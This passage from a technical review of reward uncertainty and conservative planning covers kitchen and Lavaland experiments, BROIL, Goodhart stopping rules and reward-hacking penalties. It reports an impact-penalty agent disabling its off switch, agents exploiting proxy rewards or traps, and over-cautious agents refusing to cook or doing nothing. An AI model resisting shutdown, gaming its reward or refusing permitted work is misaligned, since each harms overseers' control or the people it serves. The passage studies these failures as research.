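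Researchers can also count how often the agent stops or does nothing. This is easy to observe, but an agent that never moved would look perfectly cautious. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, therefore scored both task completion and side effects. Their agents earned 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 2 for causing a particular side effect, such as pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. An idle agent scores 0, and an agent that reaches the goal but causes the side effect scores −1. An agent that always reaches the goal averages more than 0 only if it causes the side effect less than half the time. A different penalty would change that threshold, so Turner and colleagues also reported how often each outcome occurred, including runs with neither a side effect nor a completed task.

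### Measuring informativeness

Researchers can measure informativeness by the share of candidate rewards that agree on what to do. In the same kitchen, every reward in the MIRD distribution leads to cake or toast, so all of them make dough the right next step. Under uniform points, only 75% of the rewards do, but there is a 25% chance of including a reward for pasta, which MIRD rules out.

Agreement in one kitchen may not carry over to another. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) tests agreement in new situations, using a model that infers people's flight preferences from what they say. The test generates 1,000 random sets of flights and counts how often the same flight is best under both the inferred reward and the true one. The full model scored 59.1%. A model with the exact weights of three randomly chosen features, and no information about the others, would have scored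 60%.

Regret, unlike the share of candidates that agree, shows how much a disagreement matters. It is how much less the agent earns than it would if it knew the reward. The assistant that booked Alice's $2 flight without asking had a regret of 5 points if price mattered most to her and 29 if time did, or 17 on average.

A low average doesn't rule out a bad outcome. For safety-critical tasks, *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter standard, which requires regret to be at most ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With ε = 10, the $2 flight has only a 50% chance of meeting that limit.

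The same standard can determine how many questions an agent needs to ask before acting. Suppose Alice is equally likely to want cake or toast, making the wrong dish would exceed the regret limit, and her answers are right 90% of the time. One answer makes the agent 90% sure, and two matching answers make it about 99% sure. If δ is 5%, the agent needs at least two answers. A wider distribution usually requires more questions, but only if the extra candidate reward functions imply different choices for the task at hand.

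### Why the spread of the weights is misleading

The variance of the reward weights is an unreliable measure of how broad a distribution is, because it doesn't depend on whether the rewards lead to different behaviour. In the earlier snack example, where cake had a weight of 1, toast weights of 2 and 50 both led to toast every day, but if they are equally likely, their standard deviation is 24. Equally likely toast weights of 0.9 and 1.1 have a standard deviation of only 0.1, but they lead to different snacks. Multiplying every weight by 10 would also multiply the standard deviation by 10 without changing any decision.

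*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) identifies the same problem in methods that choose questions to reduce uncertainty about the weights. Such methods may ask about a weight that affects very few choices. The paper proposes treating two rewards as equivalent if they are alike in a way that matters for the task, such as predicting the same answers when a person compares two trajectories, or ranking a set of trajectories in the same way. A third option is EPIC distance, which measures how much two reward functions differ, ignoring changes that cannot affect the best policy.

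Ellis and colleagues tested this approach on an artificial problem with 15 features, a simulated robot arm that feeds a patient, and a set of Reddit comments. In each case the program asked its questions in one setting and had to use the answers in another. For instance, it learned what counts as good writing from a forum about pets' health and applied it to a forum about philosophy. In all three tests, choosing questions by their effect on behaviour worked better than choosing them to reduce uncertainty about the weights, although the people answering were simulated. It is still unclear which measure is best, because on the Reddit comments the method that aimed to predict answers did best even when Ellis and colleagues scored the results by ranking.

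Some measures of behaviour can also mislead. Bajgar and colleagues examined an earlier method that requests demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. In their example, a grid contains a jail square that nobody can leave. Every action there is equally good, so a noisily rational expert chooses at random and remains unpredictable however many demonstrations the agent sees. The method can therefore keep asking for demonstrations from the jail forever. Regret avoids this problem because it is zero when all available actions are equally good.

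### A floor and a ceiling

Regret compares the agent with one that has full knowledge. Another useful measure is how much better the agent does than one that is simply cautious. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026) places an agent's value between two such limits. Its framework, RATTL, deals with uncertainty about how the environment works, not about the reward. The agent plans for the worst case within a range of possible environments, which shrinks as the agent learns.

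They prove that the value the agent calculates is never below that of an agent whose range stays at its widest. It is also never above the average value, under the agent's current beliefs, that an agent could obtain if it knew which environment it was in. They call this result the Safety Sandwich.

In one example, an agent has to cross a bridge. Sprinting has a reward of −1 and crawling −20, while reaching the other side is worth 100 and falling −1,000. Crawling always works, but sprinting works only if conditions are benign. When the agent gives benign conditions a probability of 50%, its calculated value is about −682, the same as the floor. At 99%, the value is about 26 and the ceiling is about 99, so the agent is roughly 91% of the way from the floor to the ceiling. The agent switches from crawling to sprinting when the probability reaches about 98.3%.

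This example supports the measure better than the method. An agent that ignored risk and maximised expected reward would switch at the same point, because planning for the worst lowers the calculated values of sprinting and crawling equally near the threshold. The floor is also far below what a cautious agent would earn, since crawling always yields 80. Ganguly and Křetínský present only theory and this worked example, and their exact algorithm is feasible only for small problems.

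The same idea could apply to uncertain rewards if researchers used actual returns. The floor would be the return of an agent that takes only actions harmless under every candidate reward function, and the ceiling would be the return of an agent that knows the intended one. If an agent using the distribution only matched the floor, the distribution would give it no useful guidance beyond caution, and if its return fell below the floor, the distribution would be worse than caution alone.

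### The planning rule

Krasheninnikov and colleagues used the penalty rule described earlier, in which the agent chooses the action that maximizes Q(s, a) − λ·Impact(s, a). Impact(s, a) is the average loss, compared with doing nothing, across reward functions sampled from the distribution.

They adapted this rule from attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues introduced for an agent with one, possibly misspecified, reward function R. The designers also supply N auxiliary reward functions, and the agent optimises

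R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The numerator adds up the changes in how well the agent could pursue each auxiliary reward, and the denominator adjusts for their scale. The auxiliary rewards don't have to include the intended one. In the crate environment, five randomly generated ones were enough to prevent the side effect. But the results depend heavily on λ. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero and made the fraction equal to 1. The goal was therefore worth 1 − λ, so an agent with λ above 1 never reached it.

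Krasheninnikov and colleagues made three main changes. They replaced the auxiliary rewards with samples from the reward distribution, counted only losses, and moved the penalty from the reward to the choice of the next action. The last change matters when a harmless first step leads to an irreversible one. Suppose a dish is worth 10, but turning the dough into either cake or toast has a penalty of 12. If the penalty is part of the reward, any plan that ends in a dish is worth −2, so the agent has no reason to make dough. Under their rule, the agent still values the dish at 10 while planning, so it makes the dough, which it can use for either dish, and stops before the penalized step.

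Because its plan ignores the penalties on later steps, the agent is then preparing a dish that it may refuse to finish. This makes sense if Alice will soon tell it which dish she wants, but otherwise the preparation may be wasted.

Counting only losses can also lead the agent to resist being switched off. The original method counts changes in either direction partly to prevent this. Turner and colleagues tested both approaches in an environment where the episode ended after two steps unless the agent disabled an off switch. The full version of the original method, which looked several steps ahead, left the switch alone. A version that counted only losses disabled it, because staying on increased what the agent could obtain compared with being shut down, and that version did not penalize increases. The kitchen has no off switch, so its tests could not reveal this problem.

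*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists other weaknesses of the original method. The method requires the agent to compute optimal values for every auxiliary reward, provides no principled way to choose λ, and does not guarantee how often the agent will stay within safe limits. The adapted rule doesn't solve any of these problems.

### The Cooking environment

The Cooking environment is a small grid in which the agent can move, cook or do nothing at each step. It can cook only when it is directly to the left of flour or dough. It can turn flour into dough or pasta, and dough into cake or avocado toast, but it cannot reverse any of these changes. The features of a state are the numbers of jars of flour, pieces of dough, cakes, toasts and servings of pasta.

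Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran each test with five random seeds, which gave the methods different random draws. They discounted future rewards by 2% per step and set λ to 1 except in the last test, where they varied it. Where a method used a Beta or Dirichlet distribution, they set its shape parameters to 0.5. The results were as follows:

| Method | Two conflicting inputs, both with a small weight on pasta | Both inputs favour cake | One input favours cake, the other toast |
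|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Does not keep the flour | Makes cake | Always makes toast |
| Gaussian | Keeps the flour | Refuses to make cake | Less robust than MIRD, but similar for all cake weights |
| Mixtures of the inputs | Makes dough | Makes cake | Less robust than MIRD |
| Mixtures of the feature-wise combinations | Keeps the flour | Makes cake | Less robust than mixtures of the inputs |
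| Uniform points | Keeps the flour | Makes cake | Less robust than MIRD |
| MIRD | Makes dough | Makes cake | Most robust, but sometimes does nothing |
| MIRD-IF | Keeps the flour | Makes cake | Second most robust, but sometimes does nothing |

### Keeping the flour or making dough

The first two tests use the same runs, with the input weights (3, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1), for which feature-wise support and strong informativeness conflicted earlier. The tests differ only in what counts as success. A method passes the test of feature-wise support if it keeps the flour and the test of strong informativeness if it makes dough, so every method that passes one fails the other.

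The agent behaved as each method's support would suggest. MIRD-IF, the Gaussian method, uniform points and mixtures of the feature-wise combinations give substantial probability to rewards that favour pasta, and with these methods the agent kept the flour. With MIRD and mixtures of the inputs, it made dough. The paper is inconsistent about the Additive method. One passage reports that the agent goes on to make cake or toast, while another groups the method with those that lead to dough. The Additive method gives the agent only one reward function, so the agent has no reason to stop at dough.

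The test also can't distinguish MIRD from mixtures of the inputs, even though only MIRD has strong informativeness. With a pasta weight of 1, every mixture leads to cake or toast. If both inputs gave pasta a weight of 2, they would still lead to cake and toast, but about 22% of the mixtures would lead to pasta. The agent would then have a reason to keep the flour under the mixtures but not under MIRD.

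A simple calculation shows when each standard is better. Suppose Alice will tell the agent which dish she wants after one step, and the right dish will be worth 1 per step for 50 steps. If she wants cake or toast, making dough immediately gives it to her one step sooner, which gains 1. If she wants pasta, making dough loses 50. So the agent should make dough only if the probability of pasta is below 1 in 51, or about 2%, and under uniform points that probability is 25%.

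If Alice never answers, neither an agent that keeps the flour nor one that stops at dough gives her a meal. Both are waiting for information that the test does not provide.

### The cake that both inputs favour

In the third test, one input reward gives cake a weight of 1 and everything else zero. The other comes from Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, a method that infers people's preferences from the current state of their environment. The kitchen already contains a cake, presumably because someone wanted one, so the method infers a cake weight of about 0.1 and weights near zero for the rest. Both inputs therefore lead the agent to make another cake.

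The agent made the cake under every method except the Gaussian one. With noise of standard deviation 1 on each input, the Gaussian method gives the cake weight a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the weight has about a 22% chance of being negative. The agent therefore avoided making the cake so that it could still do well if cake turned out to be bad.

A 22% chance that the cake weight is negative outweighs its positive mean because the agent compares making the cake now with doing nothing for one step, after which it could still make the cake. Suppose the dough is ready, only the cake weight w is uncertain, and a new cake adds w to the reward in every later step, for a total of about 49w with the 2% discount. Delaying the cake by a step loses only about 0.54 on average. Making it loses 49 times |w| whenever w is negative, which averages about 4.3 over the whole distribution.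 With λ = 1, the agent therefore does nothing, and since the comparison is the same at every later step, it never makes the cake. It would make the cake only if λ were below about 0.12.

By refusing, the agent gives up a cake with an expected value of about 27. Waiting would be sensible if Alice were about to say whether she wanted it, because the agent could then avoid the bad cases. Under these assumptions, waiting for a reliable answer is better than baking at once if the answer arrives within seven steps. If it would take longer, an agent that maximised expected reward would bake the cake immediately, but this agent would still refuse because of the penalty.

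The test therefore shows a weakness in combining the Gaussian method with this rule. An agent that followed the distribution's mean would still make a cake, so a reward distribution can be too broad for one planner and acceptable for another.

### Cake against toast

In the last test, one input rewards only toast, with a weight of 1, and the other rewards only cake. Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied the cake weight between 0.01 and 0.7, and λ between 0.01 and 5. The agent should make dough and then stop, since Alice might want either dish. If the toast reward overwhelms the cake reward, the agent makes toast instead.

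Suppose the distribution contains only the two inputs, each with probability 50%, and let x be the cake weight. Once the agent has dough, making toast immediately instead of one step later gains 0.49 on average, and giving up the cake loses about 24x. The agent stops at dough if 24λx is greater than 0.49, which means λx is above about 0.02. With λ = 1, a cake weight of 0.03 is enough. With λ = 0.01, even a weight of 0.7 is not enough.

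The Additive method always made toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were considerably more robust than any method that works directly on the weights, probably because MIRD fits its rewards to behaviour. Cake weights of 0.1 and 0.7 can both lead an agent to make cake, so a small input weight does not necessarily produce small fitted rewards.

MIRD was more robust than MIRD-IF, and mixtures of the inputs were more robust than mixtures of the feature-wise combinations. Krasheninnikov and colleagues attribute this to the imbalance described earlier, in which toast is twice as common as cake among those combinations. Wider support therefore made the agent less robust in this case. The Gaussian method was about equally robust for all the cake weights, because its standard deviation depends only on the assumed noise.

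However, MIRD and MIRD-IF sometimes led the agent to do nothing when it should have made dough. The cause was the step that fits a reward to simulated trajectories. If all ten trajectories in a sample end in toast, the algorithm may return a positive weight for toast and negative weights for cake and dough, even with a prior centred on zero. Weights of zero for cake and dough would have been more sensible. Making dough looks harmful under such a reward, so the agent leaves the flour alone. Krasheninnikov and colleagues regard this as a middle outcome, since the agent makes no progress but loses no options.

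The researchers also consider uniform points good enough if designers need the distribution only to preserve options. Using them would avoid the computation that MIRD requires.

### What the kitchen tests leave open

These results come from one small grid world with hand-picked weights. For the last test, the paper shows the most common outcome at each setting, not how often it occurred. With five seeds, this can hide a high failure rate. A method that fails 30% of the time would still have about an 84% chance of succeeding in at least three of five runs. Even five successes in five runs would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 45%.

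The tests also do not measure how well the agent serves Alice. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not choose an intended reward and calculate the agent's regret, and the agent never received an answer that would have let it finish the meal. They used the penalty rule in place of full planning under uncertainty, and they did not test active learning or support on intermediate trade-offs. Their evidence therefore covers one half of the trade-off, which is the agent's ability to keep its options open.

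No paper since 2021 appears to have repeated or extended the kitchen tests. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites the work as a study of conflicting sources and notes that a similar difficulty arises when data labelers disagree, but adds no new experiment. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) also cites the work and compares its own method with standard ways of learning from preferences and demonstrations.

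The theoretical paper *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* responds to an earlier version of the work. It finds that most sources of reward information seem to leave similar ambiguities when they come from the same environment, and suggests collecting data from several environments instead. In the kitchen, adding a second shelf of ingredients might reveal more about what Alice wants than running a second program on the same meals.

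## Simulated robots that plan for bad cases or ask

The agent in the kitchen was cautious because its planning rule penalised it for closing off options. Other researchers have made simulated robots cautious by having them plan for the candidate reward functions under which things go badly. This can keep a robot out of danger, but the robot often gives up a lot of reward. Robots that can also ask questions don't need to be cautious for as long.

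### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a grid world called Lavaland. The method treats a written reward function as evidence about the intended one. In Lavaland, a robot has to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. Its designer writes a reward function for a training map of 70% dirt and 30% grass, without thinking of lava, but the test maps are 5% lava.

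The researchers compared a robot that took the written reward literally with one that used it to infer a distribution over reward functions, drew a sample from that distribution and planned for the worst reward function in the sample. In four versions of the task, they counted the runs in which each robot entered lava.

In the simplest version, lava had its own feature, and the training map gave no evidence about that feature's weight. In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test map, lava produced the same reading as grass on one sensor and the same reading as the target on the other, so a robot that relied on the second sensor would head for the lava.

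The other two versions had no lava feature. The robot received 50 noisy measurements from each square, and their distribution depended on the terrain. The designer either fitted a reward directly to measurements of dirt, grass and target squares, or trained a classifier to recognise those three terrains and attached a reward to each label.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use only a bar chart to report the share of runs that entered lava. The cautious robot largely avoided lava in the first two versions, and it did about as well when the designer fitted the reward to raw measurements. The classifier made the task much harder for both robots. It had to label each lava square as dirt, grass or target, so there was a good chance that it would label at least one as a target. If it mislabeled 10% of lava squares this way, for example, a map with seven lava squares would have a 52% chance of containing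 at least one false target.

The robot avoided the lava because it planned for the worst case. If it had followed the mean of the distribution, it might well have treated lava as harmless. The researchers acknowledged that the worst-case rule also keeps the robot away from unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. They expected that the robot would eventually have to ask its designer follow-up questions.

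### Why worst-case planning needs a reference point

The robot in Lavaland looks for the trajectory with the highest value of

min θ·F

where the minimum is over the sampled weights θ, and F here counts the features along the trajectory. This rule has a flaw that expected reward does not. Adding a constant to one candidate reward function can change the robot's choice, even though that candidate still ranks every trajectory in the same order.

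Suppose the robot can take one of two paths and has two candidate reward functions:

| | Path 1 | Path 2 | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 5 | 3 | |
| Second candidate | 1 | 2 | |
| Worst case | 1 | 2 | Path 2 |
| Second candidate plus 10 | 11 | 12 | |
| New worst case | 5 | 3 | Path 1 |

The second candidate scores path 2 one point higher than path 1, both before and after the change. But adding 10 to its scores means it is never the worst case, so the robot stops considering it. If the candidates are equally likely, a robot that maximises expected reward takes path 1 both times.

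These constants are usually arbitrary, because they depend on where the designer put the zero of each feature. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure every candidate's score relative to a reference behaviour. If the reference is path 2, path 1 is better by 2 under the first candidate and worse by 1 under the second, so the robot stays on path 2. If the reference is path 1, path 2 is worse by 2 in the worst case, so the robot stays on path 1. In general, the robot leaves an available reference only for a behaviour better under every sampled reward.

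The choice of reference therefore determines what the robot does when in doubt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three:

- **The starting state.** The robot tends to stay where it is when the reward is very uncertain.
- **The average features from training.** The robot tries to reproduce what the written reward would have made it do on the training map.
- **The other trajectories available.** The robot looks for a trajectory that compares well with the alternatives under every candidate.

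The training features worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training map and a familiar route was usually available. The researchers expected the best reference to depend on the situation.

They also had to decide whether the robot should look for the worst reward function once per trajectory or separately at every step. Searching at every step is more pessimistic because it can combine the worst parts of different candidates, but it was much more robust in their tests. They suspected this was because the robot had only a limited sample of rewards.

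For example, suppose a map has five unfamiliar terrains, each equally likely to be good or bad, and the robot samples ten reward functions. There is a 99.5% chance that every terrain is bad under at least one of the ten, which is all the step-by-step rule needs. The chance that at least one of the ten makes all five terrains bad at once is 27%.

### Between the average and the worst case

Worst-case planning gives an improbable reward function as much influence as a likely one if it appears in the sample. A reward function with a probability of 1% has a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 10, and a 63% chance in a sample of 100. The sample size therefore affects how cautious the robot is, although designers may not choose it with caution in mind.

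In 2020, Daniel Brown, Scott Niekum and Marek Petrik proposed a compromise called BROIL, in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. Their agent infers a distribution over reward functions from demonstrations, then maximises

λ · (expected return) + (1 − λ) · (average return in the worst cases)

The designers choose what share of cases counts as the worst, such as 5%. The average over those cases is called conditional value at risk. The weight λ ranges from 0 to 1, and the agent optimizes only expected return when λ is 1 and only the worst-case average when λ is 0.

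In one example, a robot has ten equally likely candidate reward functions and three possible routes, and its designers count the worst two of the ten cases.

| Route | Return | Average | Average of the worst two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | 10 under nine candidates, −30 under one | 6 | −10 |
| Along the edge | 7 under eight candidates, −2 under two | 5.2 | −2 |
| Around it | 3 under all ten | 3 | 3 |

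The robot goes around the lava if λ is below about 0.69, along the edge if λ is between 0.69 and 0.91, and across the lava if λ is above 0.91. The three routes form a frontier, on which the robot can improve one average only by lowering the other. Switching from crossing the lava to following the edge lowers expected return by 0.8 points and improves the worst cases by 8. Switching from the edge to the long way around lowers expected return by another 2.2 points and improves the worst cases by another 5. A pure worst-case planner would go around the lava, and its designers would not see that the edge route avoids most of the harm with only a small loss of expected return.

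Brown and colleagues found that changing λ let them move between behaviour that maximised return and behaviour that minimised risk. One version of their method measures each policy's return against the demonstrator's. Designers still have to choose λ, based on how much expected return they are willing to lose to avoid a bad outcome.

### Stopping before the proxy fails

Another way to be cautious is to optimise less. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied agents that train on a proxy, a reward function that only approximates the true one. Instead of a probability distribution, they used the set of all reward functions within an angle φ of the proxy. Two reward functions at an angle of zero rank all policies in the same order. A larger φ allows for more ways the proxy could be wrong, much as a wider distribution would.

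They first measured how often optimising a proxy goes wrong. In randomly generated grid worlds, trees and other small environments, they paired true rewards with proxy rewards and trained agents on the proxy with increasing intensity. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

They explain this geometrically, representing a policy as a point whose coordinates give how often the agent takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in the same space. If the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving towards higher proxy reward also raises the true reward at first. Once the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face to raise the proxy reward further, which may lower the true reward.

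This means training should stop when the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in the agent's behaviour falls below sin φ times its highest possible value. Training further would lower the agent's reward under at least one reward function in the set. The threshold is 17% of the maximum when φ is 10 degrees and 50% when φ is 30 degrees, so training stops much sooner at the larger angle.

In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. One reason is that the true reward never fell in about four-fifths of the experiments, so stopping early in those could only reduce the reward. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

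They also derived an objective for training an agent to do as well as possible under the worst reward in the set. Up to a constant factor, the agent maximises

(behaviour in the direction of the proxy) − tan φ · (behaviour at right angles to it)

Behaviour at right angles to the proxy earns no proxy reward, but some reward function in the set will penalise it. The penalty factor is 0.18 at 10 degrees and 5.7 at 80 degrees. This objective provably has no local maxima below the best solution where training could get stuck.

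Both methods require someone to supply φ. If the true reward is further from the proxy than φ allows, the agent may do as badly as one that optimised the proxy without restraint. Karwowski and colleagues recommend their methods mainly where avoiding such a failure is essential. They also suggest that the stopping rule could be used to detect when an agent needs more information about the true reward. The agent could then refine its estimate and resume training.

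### When uncertainty does not track danger

Planning for bad cases is useful only if the agent's uncertainty is high where something may go wrong. In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give evidence that it may not be. They trained simulated robot arms on ten tasks from MetaWorld, a standard set of manipulation problems. The robots had to learn the reward from comparisons between pairs of short clips of behaviour, which a program judged in place of a person.

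Each robot had several models of the reward, of how the environment works and of the long-term value of its actions. It treated disagreement among the models as uncertainty. During training, it gave a bonus to plans with uncertain outcomes to encourage exploration. This raised average success across the ten tasks to 76.1%, from 62.6% for a version with no uncertainty bonuses and no special method for choosing comparisons.

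The researchers then reversed the sign for testing, so that the robot avoided plans with uncertain outcomes. Success rates, averaged over the course of training, fell on all four tasks:

| Task | Standard test | Uncertainty penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee Button | 86.2% | 51.0% |
| Faucet Open | 89.5% | 85.9% |
| Sweep Into | 36.4% | 6.4% |
| Drawer Open | 77.7% | 30.8% |

Nabail and colleagues speculate that their uncertainty measure is mainly useful for exploration and is not a reliable guide to risk. Models can disagree about a situation simply because the robot has rarely been in it. A robot that has seldom managed to open a drawer may therefore avoid the movements that would open it.

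The size of the effect is uncertain. The standard errors with the penalty were 20 percentage points or more on three of the four tasks. The penalty also covered uncertainty about the environment and long-term value, so the results don't isolate the effect of uncertainty about the reward. The standard test used a policy the robot had already learned, while the cautious test had the robot plan each move, which may account for some of the difference.

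Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports much better results for a similar idea. Her agent keeps five estimates of the value of each action and also receives ratings from three simulated annotators. It scores an action as

μ / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ))

where μ is the average estimated value, σₘ is the disagreement among the agent's own estimates and σₕ is the disagreement among the annotators. The factors α and β were both 0.5, and λ sets how strongly the agent discounts uncertain actions. If λ is 5, an action with an average value of 40 and a disagreement of 3 from each source scores 2.5. One with an average value of 8 and disagreements of 0.2 scores 4, so the agent prefers it.

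The main tests used grid worlds where the agent received 10 points for reaching the goal and 4 each time it entered a trap, although the true objective penalised the trap. On a 6 × 6 grid, an ordinary learning agent entered the trap about 16 times, while the agent with the full method almost never did. Measuring the disagreement without discounting for it only reduced the number of visits to 13.5. Discounting reduced it to 4 when based only on the agent's own estimates, and to 9 when based only on the annotators.

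The headline result is a 93.6% reduction in trap visits on a 10 × 10 grid, from about 4,290 to 274. But another table gives 10 visits for the same method on the same size of grid, also over the last 100 episodes. The paper also gives the gap between observed and true returns on the small grid as 3.2, but the returns it reports, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1. With a gap of 13.1, the reduction would be 83%, not the 96% claimed.

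It is also unclear how well the agent did its task. On the 10 × 10 grid, its average observed reward was 1.23, against about 166 for the ordinary agent. Singha says the low figure is intended, because the agent passes up the reward from traps. But at 4 points per visit, 274 visits over 100 episodes would already have added about 11 points per episode. An average of 1.23 therefore suggests that the agent seldom reached the goal, which was worth 10 points.

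These results may differ from the MetaWorld results because of how the test was built. One simulated annotator gave the traps erratic ratings and another found them moderately appealing, so the annotators disagreed most where the reward was misleading. Singha explicitly assumes that errors in the reward are limited where uncertainty is low. If all three annotators had been fooled in the same way, the agent would have had no warning from their ratings. Two input rewards have the same weakness when they agree and are both wrong.

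The formula also has a reference point, zero, although the paper does not treat it as one. Dividing by a larger number moves a score towards zero, which counts against an uncertain action only if its average value is positive. If the two actions above had average values of −40 and −8, their scores would be −2.5 and −4, and the agent would prefer the first, which is expected to be five times as bad. Singha's proofs that the score falls as uncertainty rises assume a positive average.

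Singha also tested her method on simulated walking robots. On one robot, standard methods earned returns of about 350, which she attributes to exploiting flaws in the simulator, while her method earned about 110. A separate policy, trained to walk without jerky joint movements, earned 108, and she used it as the standard for normal walking. Her method's lower return is a success only if one accepts that standard.

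### Asking about rewards instead of behaviour

A robot that can ask questions doesn't have to either ignore its uncertainty or avoid everything unfamiliar. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) extends inverse reward design by having the agent ask its designer to choose among a few candidate reward functions. After each answer, the agent updates its distribution over reward functions as if the designer had written the chosen one with only those options available.

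In one of their examples, Alice is designing a flight-booking agent. She first penalises price, and the agent picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, and it correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight. She never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights, because the best flight on the list happens to leave by day. Her final reward function shows which flight she likes best, but not how she would rank the rest.

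The agent can find out by asking her to choose between two reward functions that ignore stops. The best flight is an $8 daytime one under the first and a $6 overnight one under the second. She picks the first, even though neither flight is the one she wants. If the two flights have the same number of stops, her choice shows that avoiding a night flight is worth at least $2 to her.

An agent can learn more by asking the designer to choose from small sets of options than from all of them at once. If there are four possible reward functions, a perfectly rational designer asked to pick the best can give only four answers, however often the agent asks. If the designer compares them two at a time, the answers can reveal any of 24 orderings.

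The agent chooses the question with the highest expected information gain:

(uncertainty about the answer) − (average uncertainty that would remain if the true reward were known)

If two equally likely candidates predict opposite answers, the question yields one bit of information when Alice answers perfectly and about 0.53 bits when she is right 90% of the time. If she has no preference between the options, both terms are one bit and the question yields nothing, even though her answer is completely unpredictable.

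Mindermann and colleagues tested this on choosing among 100 flights with 20 features each and on moving around a grid with 20 hot and cold objects. A program answered the agent's 20 questions about a single training environment, and the agent then acted in 100 new environments. When the questions were chosen at random, offering small sets of options led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Choosing questions for how informative they were improved the results further, and the agent often identified the true reward function completely.

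The agent planned with the mean of its distribution, so these gains came from knowing more, not from caution. In one experiment, the true reward included interactions between features while the agent assumed it was linear. The answers made the agent confident in a reward function that led to poor choices, so a narrow distribution doesn't show that the questions have worked.

The method also cannot solve the lava problem, because questions about behaviour in the training environment cannot reveal the weight of a feature that environment lacks.

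### Asking while planning cautiously

In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) lets the robot collect new environments as it works and ask about them in batches. The robot asks the same question about every environment in a batch, and the designer answers separately for each one. The robot plans cautiously until the answers determine the reward.

This reduced the number of answers needed in a 12 × 12 grid world:

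| Method | Questions | Separate answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One environment | About 50 | About 50 | Close to optimal, but true reward never fully identified |
| Batches of 5, up to 5 questions each | 6 | 30 | True reward identified |
| Batches of 5, 1 question each | 3 | 15 | True reward identified |
| Batches of 10, up to 3 questions each | 1 | 10 | True reward identified |

The number of answers is the fairer measure of human effort, and by that measure the improvement is about two- to fivefold. Part of it may come from a weak baseline, because Liampas lacked the resources to run the 2018 paper's better ways of choosing questions. A program with access to the true reward supplied all the answers. He also tried asking for a single answer to cover a whole batch, which would have saved much more effort, but the distribution then did not converge on one reward function.

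Liampas compared worst-case planning with a rule that subtracts the variance of the reward from its average. Subtracting the variance with a weight of one gave the best balance between safety and reward. While the robot was still unsure of the reward, it kept to very safe routes that earned much less than the best ones. This loss disappeared abruptly when the answers to its questions had nearly determined the reward, which was also when a planner that ignored risk became optimal.

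He also introduced new features with each batch, to simulate a robot encountering things such as lava for the first time. The robot needed about 40 answers to reach optimal performance, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. Early on, the reward along its cautious routes had almost half the variance of the reward along routes chosen by a planner that ignored risk.

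If the penalty on variance is too strong, the robot can ignore its goal, which Liampas calls blindness to success. It can even choose a harmful action because the harm is certain. Suppose a useful action is worth either 9 or 11, with equal probability, and a harmful one is always worth −5. The useful action has an average of 10 and a variance of 1. If the robot subtracts 100 times the variance, the useful action scores −90 and the robot chooses the harmful one. Worst-case planning would avoid this mistake, since the useful action is worth at least 9.

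### Conflicting demonstrators and larger tasks

In *MORAL* (2022), Markus Peschl and colleagues designed an agent that learns from sources that disagree. The agent learns a separate reward function from each set of demonstrations and keeps a distribution over how much weight each reward should get. It narrows this distribution by asking a person to compare pairs of behaviours. The researchers tested the agent on a delivery task and an emergency task in which social norms conflict.

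This is close to Alice's problem, in which one program learns from her words and another from her habits. Asking her to compare meals could soon show which program to rely on more. But the agent considers only weighted sums of the learned rewards. If she wants pasta and neither program leads to it, her answers may push the agent towards whichever sum fits them best, even if the fit is poor.

These experiments used small environments or a modest number of features. AssistanceZero tested acting under uncertainty on a larger scale, with an assistant that helps a user build structures in Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals the user has. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the user's actions and the rewards, and searches ahead for good moves as the game-playing program AlphaZero does. It did better than assistants trained by imitation or by reinforcement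 learning without planning, and in a study with human participants it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. The assistant could learn about the goal by watching the user build, so it did not have to stop and ask.

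## Language models trained against uncertain reward models

The robots in these experiments had rewards built from a small number of features, such as the type of terrain. Nobody knows how to list the features of a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models usually train a second network, called a reward model, to score answers. They ask people which of two answers to the same prompt is better, then fit the reward model so that

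p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is the score. An answer that scores 1 point higher should therefore win about 73% of comparisons. This is the noisily rational model applied to two options, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model.

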